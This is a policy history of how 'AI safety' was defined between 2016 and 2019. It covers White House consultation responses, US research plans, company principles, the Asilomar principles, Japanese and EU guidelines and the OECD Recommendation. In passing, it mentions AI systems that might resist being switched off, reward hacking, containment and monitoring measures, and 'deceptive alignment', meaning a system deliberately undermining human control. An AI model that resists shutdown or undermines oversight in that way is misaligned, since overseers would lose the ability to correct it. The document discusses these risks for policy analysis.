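OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) invited the public to comment on topics including safety and control, in up to 2,000 words, by 22 July. Felten and Lyons (2016) counted 161 responses when OSTP published them in September. Respondents understood safety and control in very different ways. In the collected responses, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), one person recommends "Clarke's three laws" (presumably Asimov's), and another asks whether nobody in government has seen *Terminator*. DataKind, a non-profit that lends data scientists to charities, wrote about biased data, transparency and accountability under the heading "Safety & Control Issues".

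MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* collects excerpts on safety and the long term. Because MIRI chose them for their subject, they make superintelligence look like a bigger part of the response than it was, but they show how much the experts disagreed.

AAAI wanted the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering, and argued that losing control of an AI system "is no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. It saw speed and scale as the dangers, because machines can make decisions faster and in greater numbers than people can monitor. Its example was high-speed trading, where firms already competed to decide as quickly as possible. AAAI said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, yet it suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings, which is stricter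 than anything in the council's recommendations. The comparison with other autonomous systems holds for a trading program that moves too fast for its owners. In the passages on control that MIRI reprinted, AAAI gave no argument that it also holds for a system with a reason to resist being switched off, the case that worried Russell and colleagues.

X, the Alphabet laboratory that was then developing self-driving cars and delivery drones, endorsed the five problems as the right challenges for anyone who wanted "better and safer real-world products". Its summary, in the responses that OSTP published, changes the meaning of scalable oversight. In the paper, the problem concerns objectives that are impractical to check every time, but X describes it as making systems "independent enough not to need constant supervision". A company that sells robots would naturally want that, but an independent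 robot can still make mistakes, such as throwing away phones it should keep.

The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit" and that fears of rogue AI rest on the mistaken idea that machines can become sentient. It thought the government should focus instead on people who misuse AI, by mistake or on purpose. MIRI had explicitly set consciousness aside. It feared systems that would pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals weren't quite the intended ones. It borrowed Stuart Russell's argument that if a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Even without sentience, a delivery robot scored on trip time but not on its distance from pedestrians will brush past them to save half a second. In its discussion of bias, the National Science and Technology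 Council sided with MIRI on this narrower point, calling it a "common misconception" that complex algorithms always do what their designers choose.

Bostrom's institute proposed four "shovel ready" research topics. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, are also in the 2016 paper. The other two were value learning, which means inferring what people want without asking them directly, and interruptibility, which means removing a system's incentive to resist human interference so that people can halt it in an emergency. The council's pages on safety and control discuss neither value learning nor interruptibility, although interruptibility is the most literal sense of "control" in the debate.

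The respondents' level of concern also did not depend simply on whether they were philosophers or companies. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted doomsday scenarios kept in novels and school debating clubs, but the respondent from Boeing wrote that artificial general intelligence had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

### The same policies either way

The council discusses superintelligence in its account of the current state of AI, 24 pages before it turns to safety. It describes a scenario in which machines design better machines until people are no longer in control of their destiny "at best and extinct at worst". It concludes that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

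The council believed that general AI was at least decades away, and that in the near to medium term the government should do "almost exactly the same" things whether or not the fears about it were justified. If they were, the government would one day need people and methods able to deal with general AI. The best way to acquire them was to work on the security, privacy and safety risks of existing systems, while funding some research on later ones. The existing risks would need the same work even if the fears were unjustified.

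The best evidence for this is that some of the people most afraid of superintelligence in 2016 wanted roughly what the council was offering. MIRI wanted technical research on safety and control, recommended "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as one agenda for it, and advised against broad regulation. When the report came out, MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI reasonable. It hadn't overlooked the passage about "little impact", which it reprinted in full.

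Part of the agreement, though, comes from how the council drew up its list. The council includes long-term research as a precaution, and counts it among the measures that people who don't share the fears would also support. But someone who was sure the fears were groundless would see little point in research on keeping a superintelligence under control.

The two cases also differ on how fast AI research should advance. The National Science and Technology Council wanted steady growth in AI research, and quoted the president's chief economist, Jason Furman, whose biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it. Faster progress is mostly a gain if the main danger is ordinary accidents, but it leaves less time to learn how to control AI if the danger is a machine that nobody can control. A government worried about losing control would want safety research to stay ahead of capability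 research, perhaps by slowing the latter. MIRI warned that developers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety, and it recommended incentives for them to cooperate but did not ask for a slowdown.

The Department of Transportation planned to permit more uses of automated vehicles as evidence of safe operation accumulated. This is sensible when a crash harms a few people and engineers can learn from it. Andrew Critch of MIRI, in his own submission, which MIRI excerpted, argued against building a superintelligent machine to see what happens. He wanted a theory that could predict such a machine's behaviour before anyone switched it on, even for a test. The two approaches conflict when a test can itself do damage on a very large scale.

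The council recommended that officials track milestones on the way to general AI and that industry keep the government informed. It also noted that competition might make laboratories more secretive. Voluntary reports are enough if a surprise would do little harm, but if the fears are justified, a government would want to require reports and to plan what to do when a milestone arrives, and the council recommended neither. In an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted, Obama also saw some prudence in watching for benchmarks, and trusted that later generations would "see it coming and figure it out".

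This argument depends on human-level AI being decades away. The report's cover letter calls it "very unlikely" within 20 years. But the council also cites a survey in which half the AI researchers who replied thought it at least 50% likely by 2040, 24 years after the report. On that forecast, human-level AI might arrive within the "medium term" rather than after it.

### One paragraph in two research plans

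In *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council set out seven strategies for federally funded research. The fourth is to "ensure the safety and security of AI systems", and most of it would have fitted the workshop's subject. The council calls for systems that are "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy", and for assurance before they are widely used. It gives four reasons why this is hard: complex environments, behaviour that emerges as a system learns, variation in how people respond to it, and "goal misspecification", where the programmed goal doesn't match the intended one. The council cites a March 2015 Defense Department presentation for this list, so the problem of wrong objectives was apparently familiar in government before Amodei's paper.

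The plan also uses "reliable" in a broader sense than engineers do, explaining it as acting "as the user intended". The robot that breaks a vase every time is reliable by the engineer's definition but not by the plan's, so the plan's definition brings reliability much closer to safety.

The strategy ends with a paragraph on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". AI systems may eventually rewrite their own software, it warns, and the council calls for research on four precautions:

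- monitors that check whether a system still follows its designers' original goals
- confinement of systems during evaluation
- ways for a system to infer what its users value
- values that provably survive self-modification

These are the long-term concerns that Russell and colleagues and Yampolskiy and Fox raised, and they appear here under "safety", alongside cyber attacks and user-friendly interfaces. The same council therefore published two documents in October 2016, one that left superintelligence out of its safety section and one that included self-improving machines in its own.

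The National Science and Technology Council repeated the paragraph word for word in its 2019 update of the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, published under President Trump. This is weaker evidence of interest than it looks, because the update kept all seven strategies, put new material in front of the old text, and added an eighth strategy on partnerships with industry and others. None of the nearly 50 responses to the government's request for information (RFI) had asked it to drop a strategy. *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), released by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, also describes the 2019 plan as mostly the same as the old one.

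The new material shows more clearly what concerned officials in 2019. It covers "robust and trustworthy" AI, but is mainly about attacks on AI systems. Attackers can make a system do the wrong thing by subtly altering its inputs, learn the wrong thing by corrupting its training data, or reveal private information from that data. The council wanted proof that a system does what it is supposed to do "and no more". In one sentence, it went beyond these concerns and asked for safe methods of "containment" that keep pace with the capability of AI.

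Neither plan set research agendas for individual agencies, so no agency had to fund the work described in the long-term paragraph. The 2019 update lists what agencies had begun under the strategy since 2016. The Department of Transportation had issued new guidance on automated vehicles, and fourteen companies had published voluntary safety assessments. The intelligence and defence research agencies had announced three programmes to counter attacks on AI systems, and the Defense Department had committed to leading in "military ethics and AI safety". The list includes no programme on self-modifying systems.

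## What did companies, researchers and engineers promise under "safety"?

In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced a joint non-profit, the Partnership on AI. Its *Tenets* are eight short statements that members "endeavor to uphold". They don't contain the words "safe" or "safety". The closest wording is in an item under the sixth tenet, where members promise AI research and technology that "is robust, reliable, trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints". The tenets don't define "secure constraints".

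More lists followed over the next two years or so. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 open letter, brought more than 100 researchers and other thinkers to Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles, published as the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018), a book with a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its head of AI, Harry Shum, contains six principles. In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven. A team from several universities drew on a public consultation to write the Montréal Declaration (2018), which has ten. The table gives each document's safety clause, or the nearest thing to one.

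| Document | What must be safe | Against what | At which stage | How to check | Highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, tenet 6 | AI research and technology | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principle 6 | AI systems | Not stated | Whole operational lifetime | "Verifiably", where feasible | Five separate clauses |
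| Microsoft, reliability principle | AI systems | Unforeseen conditions, attacks, malicious data | Design, testing and use | Tests, audits, domain experts, user reports | "General" intelligence a long way off, in another chapter |
| Google, objective 3 | Google's AI systems | Unintended results that create risks of harm | Development and after deployment | Tests in constrained environments, monitoring | Not mentioned |
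| Montréal Declaration, opening sentence of principle 8 | The use of AI systems | Adverse consequences | Development | Developers' foresight; the sentence names no test | Not the subject of any of the ten principles |

### Performing as designed

Microsoft's clause is the longest, and it describes robustness almost exactly as engineers understand it. It starts from the sentence "AI systems should perform reliably and safely", under the heading "Reliability". The company argued that trust depends on how a system performs in normal conditions, in unexpected ones and under attack. It said developers should show that a system works within a clear set of parameters, and that they need a way to verify that it behaves as intended in actual use. For example, a system that looks for misplaced objects may fail in poor light, so its designers should test it in poorly lit rooms as well as typical ones.

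Microsoft also treats attacks on a system's behaviour, such as slipping malicious examples into its training data, as reliability problems. Stealing the data is a security problem and comes under a separate principle, "Privacy & Security", which is mainly about people's personal data.

Another of Microsoft's safety examples, listed under "Reliability", is better described as a case of the wrong objective, a problem Microsoft didn't name separately. Researchers built a system to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It learned that patients with asthma died of pneumonia less often than other people. The correlation was accurate, but it existed because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and treated these patients faster and more thoroughly. A hospital that followed the system might have sent them home. More testing on the same records wouldn't have revealed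 the mistake, because the same correlation held throughout them. The hospital needed to know who would die *without* treatment, but the system had learned to predict deaths among patients who received it. People caught this faulty specification because they noticed the odd result, and Microsoft recommended involving people, especially those with expertise in the subject, in design and operation.

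Google promised strong safety and security practices "to avoid unintended results that create risks of harm". This is close to the definition of an accident in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Google researchers co-wrote. Google also promised to follow "best practices in AI safety research", without saying which. Read generously, this covers all five problems in that paper and anything the field worked out later. But the field had many open problems and few settled practices in 2018, so the promise may not have bound Google to much. The short paragraphs on safety and accountability also use "appropriate" or "appropriately" four times, and leave Google to decide what is appropriate.

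The word "unintended" limits the promise in another way. A missile that hits its target has produced the result its makers intended, so a clause about unintended results doesn't rule it out. Google put weapons in a separate list of applications it would not pursue, along with surveillance that violates international norms. The same list includes a general test for applications with a material risk of harm. Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and would add safety constraints. This test differs from ISO and IEC's tolerable risk because Google itself weighs the benefits against the risks, and a large benefit to one group could justify a risk that another group never accepted.

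The Montréal Declaration has no principle named "safety". Its eighth principle, called "caution" in the published text and "prudence" on the project's website, puts the duty on people instead of systems. Everyone involved in AI development must anticipate the adverse consequences of using AI systems, "as far as possible", and take appropriate measures to avoid them. A developer who can foresee that a system will hurt someone must act even if the system works perfectly, so the principle covers the missile. It is weak on consequences that nobody foresees, as was Andrew Moore's list of bad outcomes at the White House workshop.

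### "Verifiably so"

The Asilomar safety principle calls for AI that is "safe and secure" for as long as it operates, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The principle doesn't name any hazards. A separate principle on research funding includes the question of how to make future systems "highly robust", so that they do what people want without malfunctioning or getting hacked.

Researchers interpreted the safety principle in quite different ways in comments that Conn (2017) collected for *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Future of Life Institute. Many of them focused immediately on the word "verifiably". Most people would agree with the principle at first reading, and the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene called it a "no brainer".

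Greene saw two possible meanings. It could mean a mathematical proof, which might be impossible. Or it could mean that the makers have taken steps to show that a good outcome is the most likely one, which might not be enough if there's a small risk of catastrophe. The interlock on the rotating blade easily meets the second standard. Yampolskiy and Fox had the same worry about catastrophe as Greene.

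John Havens, an executive director at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), liked the word "verifiably" because, he said, two people who disagree about what "safe and secure" means can still agree on verification. One can hand over a certificate or a checklist, and the other can ask why it stops at item 10 and leaves out items 11 to 15. This is a good argument for checklists, which bring the disagreement into the open, but somebody still has to decide whether items 11 to 15 belong on the list.

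Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, proposed pursuing safety through security. He argued that if a method can stop even a malicious attacker from making an AI system do something undesirable, the system is even less likely to do it on its own. The inference is sound as long as the designers know which actions are undesirable. A robot that nobody can trick into leaving the building may still break a vase if its designers didn't think to list that as undesirable. Anca Dragan of Berkeley made a similar point in the same article, though not in reply to Goodfellow. She thought formal verification was hard to extend to complex or learned behaviour, and that as AI advances, it becomes less clear what constraints a system should satisfy and easier to forget an important one.

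Others wanted "safe" to cover more. Havens asked for a definition that included greater well-being as well as physical safety. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic, said safety also had to mean "policy and norm-setting", because a system could be perfectly aligned with somebody's bad values. Susan Schneider, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, took the clause to cover superintelligence. She said a sufficiently intelligent system would be able to rewrite its own code, and people might not understand the program to begin with.

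Conn used two ordinary failures as examples: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up bad behaviour from the people it talked to, and the fatal Tesla crash in Florida. But Conn also wrote that any consideration of AI safety has to include value alignment, and ended by asking whether injuries include financial and emotional damage and whether a military AI may harm an attacker. The researchers were starting again from the everyday meaning of "safety", although engineers working under ISO/IEC Guide 51 already had answers to some of these questions. The guide counts property damage as harm, for example.

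### What the long-term clauses add

The Asilomar AI Principles are the best test of whether "safety" included superintelligence, because they cover both. Under the last five of the 23 principles, grouped as "longer-term issues", people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, plan for advanced AI with care proportionate to its importance, prepare for "catastrophic or existential risks", put "strict safety and control measures" on systems that improve or copy themselves, and develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

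Despite this arrangement, "safe and secure" seems to cover the dangerous machines of the future as well as products. The safety principle applies to "AI systems" without exception, and the principle on self-improvement also uses the word "safety", so the drafters didn't reserve it for products. In its own article eight months later, the Future of Life Institute discussed superintelligence and value alignment under the safety principle. The long-term clauses look more like extra requirements for special cases, but they also drop a qualification. Ordinary systems need to be verifiably safe only "where applicable and feasible", while the measures for self-improving systems must be "strict" regardless, although researchers expected these systems to be the hardest to verify.

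The drafting process probably explains some of the overlap. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began with a long list of views from existing reports, looked for common ground, surveyed invitees and revised the list. At the meeting, small groups reworked it, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle, and everyone then voted. Each of the 23 principles has the support of at least 90% of participants. A list made this way tends to collect items people can accept, and nobody has to make them fit together.

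The principle had high support, but for different reasons. Dan Weld of the University of Washington signed, and as a scientist agreed that one shouldn't make strong assumptions about the limits of AI. But the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was much more worried about job losses and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill, and he thought the talk of superintelligence distracted from both. Roman Yampolskiy defended the principle by analogy with cryptography, where people plan for the worst case. He argued that if people assume AI will become maximally capable and are wrong, they will still be in great shape.

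Yampolskiy assumes in his answer that preparation has no downside, but Weld had objected to the attention it takes up. The analogy with cryptography is also weaker than it looks. Cryptographers plan for an attacker with a stated amount of computing power and choose key lengths to match, but "maximally capable" doesn't specify an amount. Still, Weld objected to the sentence's emphasis and did not dispute what it says.

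The principle on catastrophic risk accommodates both of them more neatly. It calls for efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", and expected impact is probability multiplied by harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills eight billion people. The expected toll is 8,000, which would justify a serious effort. For a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a trillion, the expected toll is 0.008, which would justify hardly any effort, so both can sign. The principle is still closer to safety engineering than anything in Yampolskiy and Fox's 2012 paper, because it multiplies the two quantities that make up risk in Guide 51, but it sets no level at which the risk becomes intolerable.

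Two more principles matter for loss of control, and the drafters placed both under "ethics and values", among the present-day clauses. Under the value alignment principle, highly autonomous systems should have goals that "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". Dragan thought this important because robots won't revolt but will optimise whatever people tell them to, so people had better ask for the world they actually want. This is the problem of the wrong objective again, now with its own clause. Under the human control principle, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", but there is no mention of taking back decisions already delegated.

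The companies wrote much less about this. In its chapter on the future of AI, Microsoft wrote that most progress had been on narrow tasks, that there was "a long way to go" to general intelligence, and that no system could yet compete with a child's ability to understand the world through the senses. The last passage of Google's announcement, "AI for the long term", is about the company's willingness to listen, to share what it learns and to accept short-term costs, as its founders had promised in 2004. Google did write, under accountability, that its technologies would be "subject to appropriate human direction and control".

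The IEEE, an engineers' professional body, used the word "safety" in a chapter title in both drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design*, issued in December 2016 and December 2017, but in none of the headings of the finished 2019 edition. The chapter, on the "safety and beneficence" of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, does not appear in the 2019 edition, and none of that edition's eight general principles is called safety. The nearest is "effectiveness", which requires makers and operators to provide evidence that a system is fit for its purpose. Well-being, which Havens had wanted to include in the meaning of "safe", is a separate principle. The book is long and has no single safety clause to put in the table.

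### Later versions

The Future of Life Institute still publishes the 23 Asilomar principles. California supported them in a 2023 resolution, which AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) reproduces. Microsoft has also kept its six principles. Microsoft (2022) presented version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules for product teams, as a way to uphold the same values.

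Under the standard, Microsoft requires each team to define "reliable and safe behavior" for its own system and set an acceptable error rate. The company therefore has no single definition of a safe AI system, and arguably shouldn't have one, since ISO and IEC advise naming the objective instead of writing "safe". The team then lists the conditions that matter, such as input quality, sets an acceptable range for each, and tests the system within those ranges. An error rate doesn't measure how serious the errors are, so Microsoft also asks for stricter limits in some uses and requires the team to describe how each predictable failure would affect people.

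For a predictable failure that could hurt someone, a Microsoft team should if possible design the system so that the failure can't happen. If that isn't possible, the team builds a fallback and trains the people who oversee the system to deal with the failure. ISO and IEC give almost the same order for machines. For failures that nobody predicted, the team needs a plan to withdraw the whole system or turn off a feature. The plan must estimate how long that would take, but Microsoft sets no maximum. If a system for a sensitive use can't meet its release criteria, the company's Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed, and the team documents any change to the criteria.

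All this is much more definite than the 2018 sentence, and it would have made the asthma mistake easier to catch, though not certain to be caught. It also assumes that a system will stop when someone turns it off. In *Microsoft · Responsible AI*, a copy that the policy tracker ConductAtlas stored in June 2026, the principle still begins with systems that "perform reliably and safely" and then says they should perform as they were designed to, which a badly designed system can also do.

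Google, by contrast, replaced its principles. Its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) gives some idea of how the old safety clause worked in practice. The company reported reviewing hundreds of projects and described three. For a paper on synthetic speech, reviewers asked whether people could use the method to imitate someone's voice. They judged the risk limited, partly because the method needed better recordings than those found online, so Google published the paper but withheld the code and models. The other two cases concerned harmful content from outside contributors to an online store of AI components and gender bias in Google Translate. None of the three was about an accident. Google also counted 79 research papers on "AI ethics, fairness, explainability, privacy, and security", a list that omits "safety". These three cases prove little about the rest, but Google chose them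 to illustrate how the principles worked.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and the list of excluded applications with three broad tenets. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now had their own frameworks, and that there was a global competition for leadership which democracies should win. They did not mention the promises about weapons and surveillance. Fortune (2025) reported that when AFP asked about the missing promises, a Google spokesperson referred to the same post. In a letter to the company, Senator Markey's office called the new wording vague.

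Google's *AI Principles* now keep part of the 2018 safety clause under "responsible development and deployment". Google promises design, testing, monitoring and safeguards "to mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes and avoid unfair bias". This is weaker than its 2018 promise to *avoid* unintended results. The new clause is also wider, because "unintended or harmful", read literally, includes harm that somebody intended. Google used to address intended harm in a separate list, which it has since removed. A weapon would now have to pass the general tests, which are international law, human rights and whether the benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Google has also dropped the phrase about best practices in AI safety research and promises instead to invest in such research.

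The new principles don't mention loss of control either. But on the same day, Google updated its separate Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024 for its most powerful models. One addition concerns "deceptive alignment", the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. On its public-policy pages in 2026, Google describes its work under the principles and the framework separately.

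## What did governments agree to under "safety" by 2019?

Governments began work on international AI principles before most companies did. In April 2016 Japan hosted the G7's information and communication ministers in Takamatsu and proposed common rules for AI research and development. The Nation's newspaper report that month, *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), mentions a forecast that AI would surpass the human brain by 2045 and growing calls to stop AI programs from "running out of control and harming humans". In 2019 the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, endorsed a safety clause that did not mention AI running out of control.

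### Harm through actuators

Japan's first safety principle, in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, was a short one covering any "danger to the lives/bodies of users and third parties". The ministry then convened the Conference toward AI Network Society, a group of experts from universities and from companies such as Google, Microsoft, IBM and Hitachi. The conference expanded the proposal into the *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017), which has nine principles, including separate ones on controllability, safety and security. Google put these three topics into a single clause a year later.

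Under the safety principle, a system should not harm the life, body or property of anyone "through actuators or other devices". An actuator is a part that moves something, such as the motor in a robot's arm. The Conference recommends two safety engineering methods. Intrinsic safety reduces the hazard itself, for example by limiting the arm's kinetic energy, and functional safety adds a device such as an automatic brake. The office robot that breaks a vase falls under this principle, because the vase is property and an actuator moves the arm. Microsoft's example of a pneumonia system that might have sent asthma patients home probably doesn't, unless a screen counts as an "other device". The ministry's earlier wording would have covered those patients, since it didn't specify how a system had to endanger them.

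The Conference's Japanese experts put most of the problems that AI safety researchers had been writing about under controllability rather than safety. The Conference cites the 2015 research agenda on the difference between verification and validation, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on reward hacking. It says developers should test for such risks in advance and consider whether people, or "other trustworthy AI systems", could effectively monitor a system, cut it off from the network or shut it down. The statement of purpose also names "loss of control" as a risk to mitigate.

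Reliability and robustness come under the third principle, security. The Conference defines reliability as whether a system operates as intended without unauthorised people steering it, and robustness as tolerance to physical attacks and accidents. An engineer would call a robot unreliable if its brake stuck in cold weather, even with no intruder involved, and might not expect a security principle to cover that fault.

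The guidelines cover only systems that can connect to a network, and they exempt development in closed spaces such as laboratories and secure sandboxes. The Conference cited academic freedom and the size of the impact on society as reasons for the exemption, and it wanted developers to test their systems in such spaces before release. The exemption does little harm if the system is a cleaning robot in a locked room. It would have worried Andrew Critch, who had objected to testing a superintelligent machine before anyone could predict its behaviour. But the Conference explained in a footnote that it was writing mainly about narrow AI, and that its definition could also cover artificial general intelligence later.

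The Conference did not intend any of this to be binding. It asked developers to "pay attention to" controllability and security, and it thought regulation inappropriate while the technology was still developing.

### From ten requirements to seven

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The Commission wanted guidance that developers could apply, and the group wrote about safety in much more detail than Japan had. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) lists ten requirements in alphabetical order to stress that they are equally important. Robustness is eighth and safety is ninth.

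The group defined safety as ensuring that a system will "do what it is supposed to do, without harming users", resources or the environment. The robot that delivers its box but breaks a vase meets only the first of these two conditions. That distinction is much harder to see in Microsoft's 2018 clause, which was mostly about performing as designed.

The word "users" was too narrow because it left out people like the woman whom the Uber test car killed in Tempe. Under the final guidelines of April 2019, a system must do what it is supposed to do without harming "living beings or the environment", which covers her and also animals. The group dropped "resources", however, so whether the guidelines cover the vase depends on what "environment" means. ISO and IEC list the environment separately from property, so their usage wouldn't include a vase, but in machine learning a robot's environment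 is everything around it, which would.

The final guidelines have seven requirements instead of ten. They combine robustness and safety in one, "technical robustness and safety", which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises as the only way to minimise and prevent unintentional harm. The opening of the requirement, quoted by PANELFIT, a European project that wrote guidelines on data protection, calls for developers to build systems that "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm, and preventing unacceptable harm". The systems should do this even if their operating environment changes, or if other agents, human or artificial, interact with them as adversaries. The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues calls the change in environment distributional shift, and treats adversaries as a matter for security researchers.

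"Unacceptable harm" is a stricter standard than the engineers' "unacceptable risk" because it leaves out probability. Under the European sentence, developers should prevent unacceptable harm altogether. A death is presumably unacceptable, so no car could meet that standard. The group can't have meant this literally, because it also wrote that safety measures should depend on the magnitude of the risk.

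The first of the requirement's four parts, "resilience to attack and security", covers attacks on a system's data, model, and underlying hardware and software. It also covers misuse of a system that works properly, which the 2016 paper had classed as abuse and left out. PANELFIT's *Checklist* addresses misuse through a question about "dual use", meaning harmful as well as beneficial uses. One precaution it lists is not publishing the research. Google had taken a similar precaution by withholding the code for its synthetic speech.

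The second part is "fallback plan and general safety". If something goes wrong, a system might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or ask a human operator before it continues. Like the interlock on the rotating blade, a fallback plan assumes that the main system will sometimes fail. It also needs a way to detect the failure, just as the interlock needs to detect that the cover has been lifted. Nothing in the pneumonia system would have set off an alarm, because its predictions matched the hospital's records. The second part also defines safety, after the fallback plan. The group called this "general safety" because "safety" was already in the title of the whole requirement.

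The third part is accuracy, the ability to make correct judgements. If a system can't avoid occasional errors, it should be able to indicate how likely they are. This is useful to a doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction, though it wouldn't have helped with the pneumonia system.

The last part is "Reliability and reproducibility". A reliable system here works properly across a range of inputs and situations, which is close to what engineers call robustness. A reproducible system behaves the same way when someone repeats an experiment under the same conditions. In the draft, the group had wanted independent evaluators to be able to confirm a system's results, and warned that a lack of reproducibility could lead to unintended discrimination.

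The draft also covered scalable oversight, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In the part on human oversight, the group wrote that systems must continue to behave as intended "when feedback signals become sparser". The final guidelines have a longer passage on oversight but leave this sentence out. They do say that a system needs more testing and stricter governance the less oversight people can exercise over it.

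The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, went further than the EU in treating safety as technical performance. Its guide for public officials, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), divides safety into accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. It defines a reliable system as one that keeps to its designers' specification. Unlike the EU's definition, this list doesn't separately require that nobody gets hurt. The guide's table of potential harms does warn that unreliable or unsafe systems can directly damage people's wellbeing. It attributes this harm to careless data management, negligent design and questionable deployment, but a careful team can also cause harm by writing the wrong specification.

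Leslie's guide partly covers wrong objectives. It lists misdirected reinforcement learning, in which a system learns damaging ways to earn its reward, among the risks to security and robustness. DeepMind had classed such cases as specification problems. The difference matters to officials deciding what to check, because tests in harder conditions can reveal a lack of robustness but may not reveal a wrong objective.

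### "Potential longer-term concerns"

The draft also had a page on the distant future. The High-Level Expert Group on AI called the page "highly controversial," said its members had not agreed on whether, or how far, these matters were a concern, and asked the public for help.

The page lists three possible developments. The first is *artificial consciousness*, meaning systems with subjective experience, which might suffer in large numbers. The second is *artificial moral agents*, which would reach moral judgements on their own and act on them. The third is artificial general intelligence that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. A footnote describes the danger, much as Yampolskiy and Fox had, as a possible loss of human values during this self-improvement. The group wrote that these scenarios might be very unlikely from the standpoint of 2018, but that the harm could be very high,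 which justified spending money to reduce uncertainty about them.

The public consultation didn't settle the matter. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, calls the comments on general intelligence and moral agents the "most blatant example" of conflicting opinions, and says they merely reflected the same division inside the group. Smuha coordinated the group and was in a good position to know, though she doesn't say how many people were on each side.

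The final guidelines cut the passage to a short paragraph near the end, among examples of concerns that AI raises. The paragraph says that people can hypothesise certain long-term concerns and should assess them regularly. The guidelines move general intelligence, consciousness, moral agents and superintelligence to a footnote, which says that some people consider them examples of such concerns and many others find them unrealistic. They omit the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its values and the recommendation to invest in reducing the uncertainty.

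The guidelines said little about long-term risks even though people who cared about the subject were involved. CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019) notes that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was one of the 52 experts, and that two of the centre's researchers had contributed advice. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the guidelines ignored long-term risks. "Ignored" is a little strong, since the guidelines included a paragraph and a footnote on them, but neither gave developers who followed the guidelines anything to do differently.

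Tallinn and Metzinger might have gained more from two sentences under "fallback plan and general safety". The first says that the risk a system poses depends on its capabilities. The second says that developers should prepare and test safety measures proactively if they can foresee that a system or its development will pose particularly high risks. The Japanese draft had exempted most of the development process. Neither sentence mentions superintelligence, and readers who reject that idea can still apply both to a surgical robot, which may be why they caused no comparable quarrel.

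Another requirement, human agency and oversight, covers a more ordinary kind of control. The group's checklist for developers includes a question about whether they have provided a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely, but the group did not ask whether a system might have a reason to prevent people from using it.

### "Unreasonable safety risk"

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence on 22 May 2019. All 36 members and six other countries signed up to it. Under the 2019 wording of principle 1.4, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" for their whole life cycle. They should work properly and pose no "unreasonable safety risk", whether people use them normally, use or misuse them in ways that someone could foresee,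 or run them in adverse conditions.

Of the clauses written between 2016 and 2019, this one is probably the closest to the ISO and IEC guide. It allows for some remaining risk and makes designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, like the worker who wedges the switch on the blade. It doesn't define "unreasonable". The OECD's commentary on the principle, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, explains that consumer protection and other existing laws already identify unreasonable safety risks, and that governments must work out how far those laws apply to AI. This approach is sensible for a familiar product such as a toaster, but it helps less with a new kind of product, because courts and regulators have no similar cases to go by.

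Under the rest of the 2019 principle, AI developers and operators should ensure traceability, which means keeping records of data, processes and decisions so that somebody can later find out why a system did what it did. The OECD explains that these records can describe the data (where they came from and how they were cleaned, for example) without including them. For the pneumonia system, a note that the asthma patients had received extra treatment would have been more useful than another thousand patient files. Developers and operators should also manage risks continuously, in every phase of a system's life, and the principle lists privacy, digital security, safety and bias as examples. Safety is one of the four examples, although it is also in the principle's title.

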